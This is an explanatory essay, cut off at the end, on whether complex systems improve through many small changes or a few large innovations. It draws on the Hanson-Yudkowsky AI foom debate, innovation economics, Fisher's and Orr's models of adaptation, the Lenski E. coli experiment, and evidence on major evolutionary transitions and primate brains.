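# Do complex systems improve through many small changes or a few large innovations, and what does the answer imply for AI progress?

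## What does it mean for a system to improve in small steps or in large ones?

Complex systems such as organisms, economies and computer programs improve as changes to them accumulate. Researchers in several fields disagree about whether most of the improvement comes from many small changes or a few large ones. In artificial intelligence (AI), the disagreement is closely associated with Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They debated it in a long exchange of blog posts in late 2008, later published as the book *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) ("foom" is their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly). Hanson expects AI to improve the way he thinks most technology does, through many small innovations from many different teams. He wrote in the debate that effective tools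 need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky expects most of the improvement to come from a few deep ideas about how to build a mind, and argued that "Architecture is mostly about deep insights."

Forecasters care about this partly because it affects how much warning the world would get before human-level AI arrives. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview by the research group AI Impacts, Hanson first considered the extreme case in which human-level AI depends on a single discovery. If the average wait for that discovery were, say, 200 years, it would have about a 0.5% chance of arriving in the next year, and nothing beforehand would show that it was close. If human-level AI instead depends on a very large number of small discoveries, good and bad luck mostly cancel out. The wait might then be 10% shorter or longer than expected,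 and people could see roughly how far along they were.

The answer also affects how far one developer could get ahead. As Hanson acknowledges, a team that finds one very large innovation might jump well past its rivals, whereas finding one small innovation among thousands gains a team little. Progress in small steps can still be fast, because many small improvements can arrive in a short time. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace nearly all human workers, but across the whole world rather than inside one system.

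### Four questions that are easy to confuse

Much of the argument about small and large steps mixes up four questions:

- Do a few innovations account for most of the gain, or do many?
- Does measured performance rise smoothly, or does it jump?
- Does the design change gradually, or does a new design replace the old one?
- Does one group make the gains, or do many?

The answers can differ for the same system, as they do for the record speed for crossing the Atlantic, which Grace (2020) examined in *Discontinuous progress in history*. Ships held the record until 1919, and passenger liners had been getting faster a little at a time for about eighty years. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 already had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly what the fastest liners averaged in 1909. But the first planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a non-stop crossing takes about 1,600 miles, so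 sixteen years of progress in aircraft speed had no effect on the record. Then in 1919 Alcock and Brown flew across in around 16 hours, about four times as fast as the quickest liner. As far as Grace could tell, planes had improved in small steps, and the record jumped because those steps couldn't affect it until planes had enough range for the crossing.

A very important innovation can also appear in the data as gradual improvement. Hanson told AI Impacts that a big idea usually needs many small, matching ideas before it works, which smooths out the overall pace.

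A jump in performance is usually called a discontinuity. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* defines it as an advance that pushes some measure well above what past progress would predict. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human ability across most mental work.) The size of a discontinuity is the number of years that progress at the old rate would have taken to produce the same improvement. Computer chess, for example, had a discontinuity of a bit over five years in 2007. AI Impacts argues that without a large discontinuity, one party is unlikely to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and a single all-important moment of deployment is also unlikely.

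Whether one group pulls ahead depends on more than the size of the innovations. During the 2008 debate Hanson listed fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor leads the others. One of them, "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices, widens the gap. Information leaks narrow it because rivals can copy, and shared technical standards make copying easier. The effect of an innovation also depends on the system being considered. In *How Different AGI Software* Hanson points out that a single innovation can make a big difference to one product but a much smaller one to a nation, which combines the work of many firms. So, he adds, nations grow much more steadily than firms.

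Arguments about AI often conflate these questions. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) cited DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. The program had a simpler design than its predecessor, with one neural network instead of two. It learned without any human games and reached superhuman play in three days. A single lab had built it, and nobody else could readily match it. These facts concern the program's design, its performance and who made the gain. None of them measures how much of the total progress in computer Go came from a few large ideas.

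### Parts and architecture

Judging whether a design has changed requires distinguishing a system's parts from their arrangement. Henderson and Clark (1990) drew this distinction in *Architectural Innovation* while trying to explain why established manufacturers sometimes fail when a product changes only slightly. They define a component as a physically distinct portion of a product that performs a well-defined function and embodies a core design concept, such as using an electric motor to turn a fan. The architecture is how the components fit together into a working whole. An architectural innovation links existing components in a new way but keeps the core design concept behind each one.

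Henderson and Clark illustrate the idea with a maker of large ceiling fans. For this firm, a better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental innovation. A portable fan is an architectural one. It still has a blade, a motor and a control system, but the motor now sits in the room beside the blade, and blade size, motor size, housing weight and airflow constrain each other in new ways. Central air conditioning is a radical innovation because it introduces compressors and refrigerants as well as a new arrangement of parts. Henderson and Clark also describe modular innovation, which changes the concept behind a component but not the architecture, as when a digital dialling device replaces an analogue one in a telephone. They call these distinctions "matters of degree", so an innovation may not fit neatly into one category. With neural networks, people tend to use "architectural" more broadly,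 for any change in how the parts connect, whether or not it also adds new parts.

An architectural innovation can look small. In the mid-1970s, Xerox's competitors brought out copiers that were much smaller and more reliable than traditional machines. The new copiers needed little new science or engineering, and Xerox had invented the core technologies. Xerox still took almost eight years to produce a competitive model, and it lost half its market share in that time. Henderson and Clark explain that a firm's knowledge of how components fit together becomes part of its structure and procedures, so employees have trouble noticing when that knowledge is out of date.

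How gradually a design seems to improve can also depend on which period one examines. Early cars ran on petrol, electricity or steam, and had steering wheels or tillers. Once the industry had settled on what Henderson and Clark call a dominant design, engineers stopped revisiting those choices and mostly improved components within a stable architecture.

Hanson and Yudkowsky use the word a little differently. In their debate, they contrast a mind's architecture, the general machinery it uses to learn and think, with its content, the knowledge and skills it has built up.

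A neural network is a program made of many simple units, usually in layers, with adjustable numbers that set how strongly the units influence each other. Training changes those numbers to improve the network's outputs. The network's architecture, in the engineering sense, is the pattern of connections between its units. Most language models since about 2018 have used the transformer architecture, which can relate a word in a passage directly to distant words. The main architecture before it, the LSTM (long short-term memory), processes a passage in order and carries forward a running memory of earlier words. Developers usually train a language model in two stages. Pre-training uses large amounts of general text, and post-training teaches the model to handle particular tasks and to reason. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Researchers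 often express the benefit of a better method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which the method cuts the compute needed to reach the same performance.

### Counting the gains

Hanson calls progress lumpy when it arrives in fewer, larger packages. Progress is lumpier when more of the total improvement comes from a few large innovations, rather than from many small improvements that leave the basic design unchanged. Any measurement of lumpiness depends heavily on how one adds up the improvements.

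Take a system that improves about 1,000-fold through eleven changes. Ten of them each multiply performance by 1.5, which makes about 58-fold together. The other multiplies it by 17.3. One way to divide the credit is to count added units. If performance starts at 1 unit and ends near 1,000, each change gets credit for the units it added when it arrived. Another way is to use log shares. If a change multiplies performance by *f*, and all the changes together multiply it by *F*, then

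log share = log *f* / log *F*.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the shares always add up to 100% and don't depend on the order of the changes. The table shows each method's result for the large change.

| When the 17.3x change arrives | Performance before | Performance after | Share of added units | Log share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 17.3 | under 2% | 41% |
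| After five small changes | 7.6 | 131 | 12% | 41% |
| Last | 58 | about 1,000 | 94% | 41% |

Measured in added units, the same change can account for nearly all of the improvement or almost none of it, depending only on when it is made. Measured by log share, the ten small changes account for 59% of the improvement and the large one for 41%, regardless of order. Each small change has a log share of just under 6%, so the large one contributes about as much as seven small ones.

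Added units make sense when people care about the units themselves, such as dollars earned. Log shares make more sense when improvements multiply each other, as gains in speed or efficiency usually do. Even with log shares, Hanson and Yudkowsky could still disagree about the result. Hanson could point out that the small changes together produced most of the improvement, and Yudkowsky could reply that one of the eleven changes produced two-fifths of it.

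Log shares assume that a change gives the same improvement factor whenever it is introduced. If the large change gives 17.3x only once the small ones are in place, and much less without them, no single division of the credit is correct. The result also depends on where one innovation ends and the next begins. Seven successive changes of 1.5x multiply to about 17x, so a team that introduced and tested its large change in seven such steps would record no large innovation.

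Log shares also don't work when performance starts at zero, because no multiple of zero is greater than zero. A reader commenting on Hanson's post gave the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many improvements went into it, none of which produced any explosion by itself, and then the maximum yield went from 0 to 22 kilotons. AI Impacts has the same problem with discontinuities, so it treats rises from zero separately.

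### Heavy tails

The worked example has changes of only two sizes, but real innovations usually vary more. The essay *One Process* ranks a set of improvements by size and finds many of medium size, on a curve that looks close to a power law. In the simplest power law, the second-largest item is half as large as the largest, the third is a third as large as the largest, and so on.

Power laws are one kind of heavy-tailed distribution, in which the probability of very large values falls off more slowly than exponentially. Wealth is distributed this way, and the value of innovations seems to be too, but human height is not, since no adult is five times as tall as the average. *The size distribution of innovations revisited* examined data that included valuations by patent holders in the Netherlands and the UK, and Harvard University's licence revenues. Overall, the values resembled a lognormal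 distribution (one in which the logarithms follow a bell curve), but the study argues that the tails are fat.

In a heavy-tailed distribution, most innovations can be small while a few hold most of the value. *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (Scherer and Harhoff, 2000) found that the top 10% of cases in its samples captured between 48% and 93% of total returns. This appears to conflict with Hanson's claim that research on innovation clearly finds most of the value in many small innovations.

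The conflict is probably smaller than it looks. Returns are sums of money, so the study counts in added units, and a tenth of a large sample can still be many innovations. Suppose there are 1,000 innovations whose values follow the simple power law above. The top 100 then hold 69% of the value, well inside Scherer and Harhoff's range, but the largest one holds only 13%. That supports "a few large innovations" only if a hundred counts as a few.

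The steepness of the curve also matters a great deal. If value falls with the square of the rank, so that the second-largest innovation is worth a quarter of the largest, the top innovation accounts for 61% of the total. If value falls only with the square root, the top innovation accounts for less than 2% and the top 100 for 30%. All three curves describe a world with many small innovations and a few big ones, so we can't settle the dispute from that description alone.

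Heavy tails also make single examples weak evidence. In reply to Yudkowsky's use of AlphaGo Zero, Hanson argued that one unusually big earthquake should not much change estimates of how often big earthquakes happen, though two large AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence. The comparison works best when there is a long record of past events, as there is for earthquakes. In a young field with few measured innovations, one very large gain should change the estimate more.

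## Do organisms adapt through many small genetic changes?

Organisms offer a better record of improvement than most technologies do, because biologists can count the genetic changes behind an adaptation and sometimes measure each one. Most mutations (changes in an organism's DNA) do harm or make no difference. A few raise fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants an organism leaves, and natural selection tends to spread those. *The evolutionary genetics of adaptation* (Orr, 1999) points out that nearly all the textbook examples from nature, such as plants that tolerate heavy metals, seemed to involve a few genes with large effects. Most theorists had nonetheless assumed for decades that adaptation used very many mutations, each with a tiny effect.

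### Fisher's geometric model

The main argument for small steps comes from Ronald Fisher, a founder of population genetics. He set it out in 1930 in no more than a page, according to *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics* (Tenaillon, 2014).

Suppose an organism has *n* independent traits, such as body length and thickness of fur. Each trait is an axis, so the organism is a point in a space with *n* dimensions. The optimum is the point with the best combination of traits for the current environment, and fitness falls as the organism's distance *z* from it grows. A mutation moves the organism a distance *r* in a random direction, and is beneficial if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

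With two traits, the organism sits on a circle centred on the optimum, and helpful mutations land inside that circle. A very small mutation lands inside in nearly half of all directions, because the circle's edge is almost straight over such a short distance. A larger mutation lands inside in fewer directions, because the edge curves away. A mutation longer than the circle's diameter, 2*z*, can't help in any direction.

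Extra traits make large mutations much less promising. Let θ be the angle between the mutation and the line from the organism to the optimum. After the mutation, the squared distance to the optimum is *z*² + *r*² − 2*zr* cos θ. That is an improvement only if cos θ is greater than *r*/2*z*. In a space with many dimensions, most random directions are close to a right angle with any given line, so cos θ is usually near zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√*n*. For more than about ten traits, its distribution is close to a bell curve, which gives

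chance that a mutation helps ≈ 1 − Φ(*r*√*n* / 2*z*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

For an organism with 25 traits at distance 1 from the optimum, a mutation of size 0.1 has about a 40% chance of helping. At size 0.5 the chance is 11%, and at size 1 it is 0.6%. With 100 traits, even a mutation of size 0.5 has only a 0.6% chance. In a University of Rochester press release, Orr illustrated Fisher's reasoning with a television. A minor adjustment inside the set might improve the picture, but rewiring everything at random almost certainly won't. Fisher concluded that complex organisms adapt mostly through very small steps.

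### Why some of the steps are large

In 1983 the geneticist Motoo Kimura pointed out that Fisher had ignored luck. A new mutation starts out in a single individual, which may die or fail to reproduce for reasons unrelated to the mutation. The chance that a helpful mutation spreads is only about twice its advantage, so although small mutations often help, most of the helpful ones are lost. One that raises fitness by 1% still disappears about 98% of the time.

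The table combines Fisher's and Kimura's effects for the same 25-trait organism. It uses a standard version of the model, in which fitness at distance *z* is *e* to the power −*z*²/2.

| Size of mutation | Chance that it helps | Chance that it helps and spreads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49% | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 27% | 1.6% |
| 0.5 | 11% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.08% |

A mutation of size 0.25 is about ten times as likely to succeed as one of size 0.01. Kimura therefore expected medium-sized mutations to contribute most. But small mutations probably arise more often, which would put the answer somewhere between Kimura's and Fisher's.

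Kimura's result describes a single step, but adaptation usually takes several, and Orr worked out how large the steps are on the way to the optimum. After the first step the organism is closer to the optimum, so a mutation that used to be a reasonable size may now overshoot. In the example above, a mutation of size 0.5 has an 11% chance of helping at distance 1 but only 0.6% at distance 0.5. Successive steps therefore get smaller on average, by a roughly constant proportion according to *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution*. Taken together, the step sizes approximately follow an exponential distribution, with many small steps and a few large ones, which tend to come early.

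Orr (1999) ran simulations, most of them with 25 traits, under several assumptions about which mutations occur. The exponential pattern held as long as small mutations were more common than large ones and the average mutation was small compared with the starting distance. Orr (2002), in *The Population Genetics of Adaptation*, found a similar result with a model of DNA sequences that doesn't use Fisher's geometry. In that model, the first step and the largest step accounted for a large share of the total fitness gain.

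An exponential distribution is only moderately concentrated. The largest tenth of the steps makes up about a third of the total size, and the largest of 20 steps averages 18% of the total. The returns to innovation that Scherer and Harhoff studied were more concentrated: the top tenth of cases accounted for at least 48% of the total.

Orr's result also depends on the environment changing once and then staying constant. Matuszewski, Hermisson and Kopp (2014), in *Fisher's Geometric Model with a Moving Optimum*, let the optimum move gradually and found that the sizes of the steps depended heavily on its speed. This fits Fisher's reasoning, because a population that keeps up with a slow change stays close to the optimum, where large mutations nearly always overshoot.

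Laboratory results give the theory some support. Schoustra, Bataillon and colleagues followed a fungus through several successive helpful mutations (*The Properties of Adaptive Walks in Evolving Populations of Fungus*, 2009). A few of these mutations, with effects of varying size, accounted for most of the adaptation.

### Lenski's experiment with bacteria

The longest experiment of this kind began in 1988, when the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from the same strain. They live in flasks of a simple medium where glucose, their food, is scarce. Every day researchers move 1% of each population to a fresh flask, and the bacteria multiply about a hundredfold, which takes 6.6 generations. The researchers freeze samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. By 2023 the populations had passed 77,000 generations, according to the experiment's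 website, The LTEE (short for long-term evolution experiment).

Researchers measure fitness by putting evolved bacteria and their ancestors in one flask and comparing how much each grows. The result shows how well the bacteria compete, which can differ from how well a population does alone. *The stagnation paradox* notes that evolved populations produce fewer cells than the ancestor when the two grow separately, partly because the evolved cells are larger.

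The bacteria's fitness rose in visible steps early on. *What is adaptation by natural selection?* attributes this to the large effects of helpful mutations during roughly the first 2,000 generations. According to Tenaillon, the largest effects on fitness were up to 10%. Discover's *Lessons from a 28 Year-Long Evolutionary Experiment* reports that the bacteria were about 30% fitter than their ancestor after 2,000 generations and 80% fitter after 50,000. On a logarithmic scale, about 45% of the fitness gain came in the first 4% of that time.

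In 2013 Michael Wiser and colleagues examined whether the gains would eventually stop, work that *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories* describes. They compared two curves for fitness after *t* generations, with the ancestor's fitness set at 1:

- a hyperbola, 1 + *at*/(*t* + *b*), which levels off at 1 + *a*
- a power law, (1 + *bt*)^*a*, which has no upper limit

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two curves. On the power-law curve, each tenfold increase in time eventually multiplies fitness by the same factor, so improvement slows but never stops. Both curves fitted 50,000 generations of data well, but the power law fitted much better. When fitted only to the earlier data, it also predicted later fitness accurately.

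The slowdown is consistent with Orr's shrinking steps, but it is weak evidence for them. *The impact of macroscopic epistasis on long-term evolutionary dynamics* (2014) compared several models with the experiment's results and found that a slowing fitness curve barely distinguishes between them. Even models in which mutations don't affect each other's value can produce such a curve. For example, helpful mutations might become rarer without their benefits getting smaller.

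*The evolution of robustness and fragility during long-term bacterial adaptation* (Chihoub, Pintard and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence by measuring the effects of the same set of mutations at different stages across 15,000 generations of the experiment. As the bacteria became better adapted, both helpful and harmful mutations had smaller effects. Jagdish's 2023 thesis, *The dynamics of fitness and pleiotropy in a long-term evolution experiment with Escherichia coli*, found that a population that had already adapted for more than 30,000 generations still gained fitness whenever a helpful mutation took over, though this happened much less often than before.

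### How one population came to eat citrate

Besides glucose, the medium in the flasks had always contained citrate, with about twelve citrate molecules for every glucose molecule. *E. coli* normally can't take in citrate when oxygen is present, but Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that one of the twelve populations had started growing on it after more than 30,000 generations. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, noted that none of the other eleven had done so.

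The long wait might have meant that the change needed one extremely rare mutation, or that other mutations had to come first. To find out which, Blount and colleagues revived 270 bacteria from different points in the population's history and let their descendants evolve again. The replays produced 17 new citrate users, descended from 13 of the 270 bacteria. All 13 dated from generation 20,000 or later, so something earlier in the population's history had made the change more likely.

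In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) then sequenced the genomes of 29 bacteria from the population and divided the process into three stages: preparatory mutations, an enabling mutation and refining mutations.

*E. coli* already has a gene for a protein that brings citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. Around generation 31,000, the enabling mutation occurred when a copying error duplicated a stretch of 2,933 DNA letters. This placed the second copy of the gene next to a different promoter (a piece of DNA that turns on nearby genes) that is active when oxygen is present. The mutation created a new arrangement of an existing gene and an existing promoter, much like an architectural innovation in Henderson and Clark's sense.

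At first, the new ability to grow on citrate was almost useless. When the researchers built the new arrangement into a bacterium that already had the preparatory mutations, the bacterium gained an advantage of only 1.0%, about a tenth of the effect of the largest early mutations. It took more than 60 hours to start growing on citrate after the glucose ran out, but in the experiment the researchers move the bacteria to a fresh flask every 24 hours.

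Citrate use became a large advantage only after further refinement. More duplications gave later bacteria up to nine copies of the 2,933-letter stretch, and so more copies of the new arrangement, which forms wherever one copy of the stretch meets the next. A test strain with many copies grew about as well as citrate users from generation 33,000. Around that generation, citrate users became the majority and the total population grew several-fold. Later experiments indicated that the main cause of this expansion was a mutation affecting another transporter, which lets cells recover a compound they release in exchange for citrate. Under either explanation, the expansion came roughly 2,000 generations after the enabling mutation.

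The preparatory mutations are harder to identify. When given many copies of the new arrangement, the ancestor grew on citrate only slowly and unreliably, while bacteria from the lineage that had produced the citrate users grew well. From this and the replays, Blount and colleagues infer at least two preparatory mutations. *Fine-tuning citrate synthase flux potentiates and refines metabolic innovation* traces part of the effect to citrate synthase, an enzyme cells use to process food. Changes to this enzyme helped both before and after the enabling mutation. Leon and colleagues argue that the innovation also had to wait until competition eased. In the early years, a lineage with a 1% advantage would have had little chance against rivals that were gaining mutations several times as beneficial.

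The citrate users needed the enabling mutation, but it did little without the mutations before and after it, so no log share would describe its contribution properly. Once the earlier mutations were present, several others could also have taken its place. In 19 citrate users from replays, Blount and colleagues found duplications with different boundaries, pieces of mobile DNA that had landed near the gene, and a large inverted section of the genome, all of which affected the same transporter gene.

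### Human height and stickleback armour

Bacteria in a flask reproduce without sex and adapt mainly through new mutations. Animals and plants that reproduce sexually already have a lot of genetic variation, and selection can act on all of it at once. Some traits are highly polygenic, meaning that very many genetic differences affect them.

Human height is the best-studied case, and about 80% of its variation is heritable. To find the DNA responsible, researchers use genome-wide association studies, which test each common variant in many people's genomes for a link with the trait. The first three such studies of height found 54 relevant places in the genome, which explained only about 5% of the variation, according to *Predicting Physical Appearance from DNA Data*. A study of more than 180,000 people raised the count to 180, but these still explained only about 10%, according to *Forensic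 skeletal and molecular anthropology face to face*.

In *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height*, Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues (2022) studied 5.4 million people and found 12,111 independent variants associated with height. According to *Estimating the Number of Polygenic Diseases*, these account for nearly all of the heritability due to common variants among Europeans, though the map is much less complete for other ancestries. Even if the 12,111 variants explained everything heritable about height, each would account on average for less than 0.007% of the variation in height.

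A trait like this can change a lot without any single gene variant becoming much more or less common. Suppose 10,000 variants each add half a millimetre of height per copy, and everyone has two copies of each gene. If selection makes each variant one percentage point more common, average height rises by 10 centimetres. Biologists call this polygenic adaptation. It is close to Fisher's picture, except that the small changes happen at the same time rather than one after another.

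However, height studies don't show that humans evolved this way. They measure differences among people alive today, so they could miss large changes that everyone now shares. They also cover mainly common variants, and selection tends to keep harmful variants with large effects rare.

The threespine stickleback, a small fish, shows the opposite pattern. When the last ice age ended, sticklebacks from the sea colonised many new lakes and streams, and the separate populations repeatedly evolved the same changes. Marine sticklebacks usually have 32 or more bony plates along each side, while freshwater ones usually have seven or fewer, according to *A recurrent regulatory change underlying altered expression and Wnt response*. *Molecular mechanisms of Eda‐mediated adaptation to freshwater in threespine stickleback* identifies a single gene, *Eda*, as the main cause of this difference.

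*(Non)Parallel developmental mechanisms in vertebrate appendage reduction and loss* counts more than 100 freshwater populations that have also reduced or lost the spines and bones of the pelvis. *The role of gene expression in ecological speciation* reports that one region of the genome explains over two-thirds of the variation in pelvic size. That region contains the gene *Pitx1* and a short piece of DNA that turns the gene on in particular tissue. When small deletions disable that piece of DNA, the pelvis shrinks or disappears.

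These genes do have large effects, but they are weaker evidence for large steps in general than they first appear. In both cases the fish lost a structure, and breaking one genetic switch can remove something that took many changes to build. The change at *Eda* may also not be a single step. The stretch of DNA there that differs most consistently between marine and freshwater fish contains three genes, and *Eda* alone affects at least three traits, according to *Adaptation via pleiotropy and linkage*. Fish usually inherit neighboring mutations together, so several smaller ones can look like one large one.

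### Why large effects are easier to find

A study with few individuals will miss most small effects and tends to exaggerate the effects it does find. Suppose a gene's true effect is 1 unit, random error in the estimate is typically about 1 unit, and researchers report only estimates above 2. They will detect the gene about 16% of the time, and when they do, their average estimate will be 2.5 units. Geneticists call this exaggeration the Beavis effect, after William Beavis, who described it in the 1990s.

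Orr knew about the problem but didn't think it explained away the evidence for large effects. One of the studies he relied on examined about 500 monkeyflowers, and some of the fruit fly studies used thousands of flies. Other evidence for large effects doesn't depend on this kind of estimate. Insects from at least three orders evolved resistance to the same insecticide through the same change to one protein, which would be very unlikely if thousands of interchangeable small mutations had produced the resistance. Insecticide resistance is an extreme case, though, because the poison kills most insects that aren't resistant.

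The choice of traits adds another bias, because a fish that has lost its armour attracts more attention than one that is slightly slimmer. *Ontogeny of escape response and body shape in threespine stickleback* notes that researchers have rarely measured how even well-known large-effect genes affect fitness in the wild across generations. A gene might explain most of the difference in a trait but only a modest part of a population's adaptation to its new habitat.

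The evidence fits Orr's account better than Fisher's, at least for adaptation within an existing body plan. Most of the changes are small, but a few larger ones account for a disproportionate amount of the adaptation, especially soon after the environment has changed. That amount varies a lot from trait to trait. We can't use Fisher's model to tell whether major evolutionary transitions, such as the origin of complex cells, happened the same way, because the model's list of traits is fixed in advance and only their values can change.

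## Did the largest steps in evolution, including human intelligence, need new architecture?

In 1995 the biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry examined what they called the major transitions in evolution. Unlike the adaptations in Fisher's and Orr's models, these changes produced new kinds of organism. *Early evolution without a tree of life* lists their original eight: replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and proteins, cells with a nucleus, sexual reproduction, multicellular life, colonies, and human societies.

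In many of these transitions, units that used to reproduce alone could then reproduce only as parts of something larger. For example, genes that had copied themselves separately joined into chromosomes. In Henderson and Clark's terms, this is close to an architectural innovation. The initial benefit may have been ordinary. *Transitions in cognitive evolution* suggests that chromosomes could have spread because linked genes replicate at the same time, which reduces conflict between them. Chromosomes only later made possible the gene networks that complex organisms depend on.

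We can't judge from the list how much of evolution happened in large steps, because Maynard Smith and Szathmáry chose the transitions for their large consequences, and nobody has measured what share of all improvement they account for. Simpler organisms also carried on alongside the new forms, as *Viruses and mobile elements as drivers of evolutionary transitions* points out. Critics add that the list mixes different kinds of change. According to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, they object that human societies don't fuse free-living individuals into a new, larger individual.

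### The merger behind complex cells

Animals, plants, fungi and many single-celled organisms are eukaryotes. Their cells have a nucleus, internal compartments and usually mitochondria, which supply most of the cell's energy. Bacteria and archaea, the two groups of simpler cells, have no nucleus or mitochondria. Mitochondria descend from a bacterium that came to live inside another cell, which is called endosymbiosis. The host was probably an Asgard archaeon.

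The merger that produced mitochondria looks like a rare, single, very large step. All known eukaryotes have mitochondria or had ancestors with them, and *Breath-giving cooperation* notes that nobody has found a second origin of mitochondria or of eukaryotes. But one surviving origin is weak evidence that the merger was improbable, because other lineages may have begun a similar merger and died out. Eukaryotes have also taken in photosynthetic bacteria at least twice since then, so mergers may be less rare once cells can engulf other cells.

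Biologists disagree about how much of the complexity of eukaryotic cells came from the merger that produced mitochondria. *ATP requirements for growth reveal the bioenergetic impact of mitochondrial symbiosis* describes theories in which most other features of these cells arose in response to the bacterium living inside the host, and the energy it supplied made the new complexity possible. In *Response to Martin and colleagues*, Lynch and Marinov (2018) deny that mitochondria gave eukaryotes any such energy advantage. Gradualists think the host was already complex when the bacterium arrived.

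Kay, Spang and colleagues (2025), in *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, tried to work out the order of events by dating duplications in 135 gene families. After a copying error duplicates a gene, the two copies slowly diverge, so the differences between them give a rough date for the duplication. The host's ancestors split from their closest known archaeal relatives about 2.9 billion years ago, and the last common ancestor of today's eukaryotes lived 1.7 to 1.8 billion years ago. Kay and colleagues place the merger around 2.2 billion years ago, when genes from the mitochondrion's ancestor began to duplicate. By then, 85% of the duplications they dated in archaeal genes had happened, including duplications of genes for the cell's internal skeleton and for transport between its compartments.

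Tobiasson, Luo and colleagues (2026) reached a compatible conclusion in *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* by tracing where the core genes of eukaryotes came from. Asgard archaea accounted for about half of the statistical weight in the best-supported cases. The mitochondrion's ancestor contributed mainly to energy processing. However, counting genes doesn't measure how much each one mattered, and a few energy genes could have been crucial.

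The dates are also uncertain. Kay and colleagues had to leave out genes that first appeared in eukaryotes. A reply to their article, *Eukaryogenesis*, calls it premature to discard theories in which the merger came early, because the new timeline relies on a single type of analysis. If the timeline is right, the host changed for about 700 million years before the merger, and the combined cell changed for at least another 400 million years afterwards. The merger was still a large architectural step, since it put one organism inside another.

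### Multicellular life

Multicellularity has evolved separately at least 25 times by a common count, including in the ancestors of animals, land plants and brown algae. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* contrasts it with the origin of complex cells, which joined two unrelated organisms. Multicellularity may have evolved much more often partly because it joins related cells, which only need to stay together after dividing and don't have to find each other.

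William Ratcliff and colleagues evolved a simple form of multicellularity in the laboratory from brewer's yeast, which normally lives as single cells. Every day they let the yeast settle briefly and moved only what had sunk to the bottom into fresh liquid. This favoured clusters, which sink faster than single cells. *Oxygen suppression of macroscopic multicellularity* stresses that the procedure is a way to select for size and doesn't imitate any particular natural environment.

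Yeast can evolve snowflake-shaped clusters in as little as seven days, according to *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast*. The clusters form when a single mutation disables the gene *ACE2*, which leaves new cells attached to their mother cells. As a cluster grows, its cells crowd each other until a branch snaps off and starts a new cluster. Each new cluster descends from a single cell, so its cells are usually genetically identical. This limits conflict between them and lets selection act on whole clusters. The benefit follows from the geometry of the branches and required no further mutations.

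Experiments with other species have produced the same result. *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence* describes a similar experiment with a yeast separated from brewer's yeast by about 100 million years of evolution. All ten populations evolved clusters within about 70 generations. Both yeasts probably have multicellular ancestors, which might have made the change easier, but Ratcliff's group has also evolved clusters from a single-celled alga with no known multicellular ancestor.

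A cluster of identical cells is still far from an animal. In a longer experiment that Ratcliff's group published in 2023, snowflake yeast took about 3,000 generations to form clusters visible to the naked eye, roughly 20,000 times as large as the early ones. The cells gradually grew longer, and eventually their branches tangled, which held a cluster together even when individual attachments broke. In nature, only about six lineages have gone on to evolve large bodies with specialised tissues. So the change in architecture seems to have been much easier than the many improvements that followed it.

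### Sudden changes in the fossil record

Fossils also provide evidence for large steps, since many species in the fossil record barely change for millions of years and new ones appear abruptly. Palaeontologists had usually attributed this pattern to missing fossils, but in 1972 Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould argued that it was largely real and named it punctuated equilibrium. They proposed that new species usually form in small, isolated populations over a geologically short time, then change little.

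Critics, including the biologist Richard Dawkins, replied that a change can look sudden in the fossil record and still be gradual from one generation to the next. Dawkins used a calculation by the botanist Ledyard Stebbins, in which a 40-gram animal the size of a mouse evolves to weigh 6 million grams, as much as an elephant, by getting only 0.1% heavier each generation. Nobody watching could detect the trend, yet the animal would reach the size of an elephant in just 12,000 generations. At five years per generation, that is 60,000 years, too short to show up in most sequences of fossils.

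Eldredge and Gould could accept this, because their theory didn't require large mutations. They disagreed with their critics mainly about when change happens, and whether it is concentrated around the time new species form. They have some support on that point. In 2007 the palaeontologist Gene Hunt analysed more than 250 fossil sequences and found that only about 5% showed sustained change in one direction. Roughly half of the rest drifted randomly, and the other half changed little. Steady improvement is uncommon in fossils, but we can infer very little from this about the size of the individual genetic changes.

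### Is the human brain a scaled-up primate brain?

Hanson told AI Impacts that evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and other primates could change his view of intelligence. As he understands the research, their architecture is much the same, and humans are somewhat better at a few things.

Counts of brain cells mostly support him. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel (2013, *In the Light of Evolution*) reviews her laboratory's counts, made by turning brain tissue into a liquid suspension of cell nuclei. The average human brain has about 86 billion neurons, as many as expected in a primate brain of its size. Azevedo (2009) found that the cerebral cortex makes up 82% of the brain's mass but contains only 19% of its neurons, a share typical of mammals.

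| Species | Neurons (billions) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 |
| Gorilla | 33 |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 |
| Early *Homo* species | about 50–60 |
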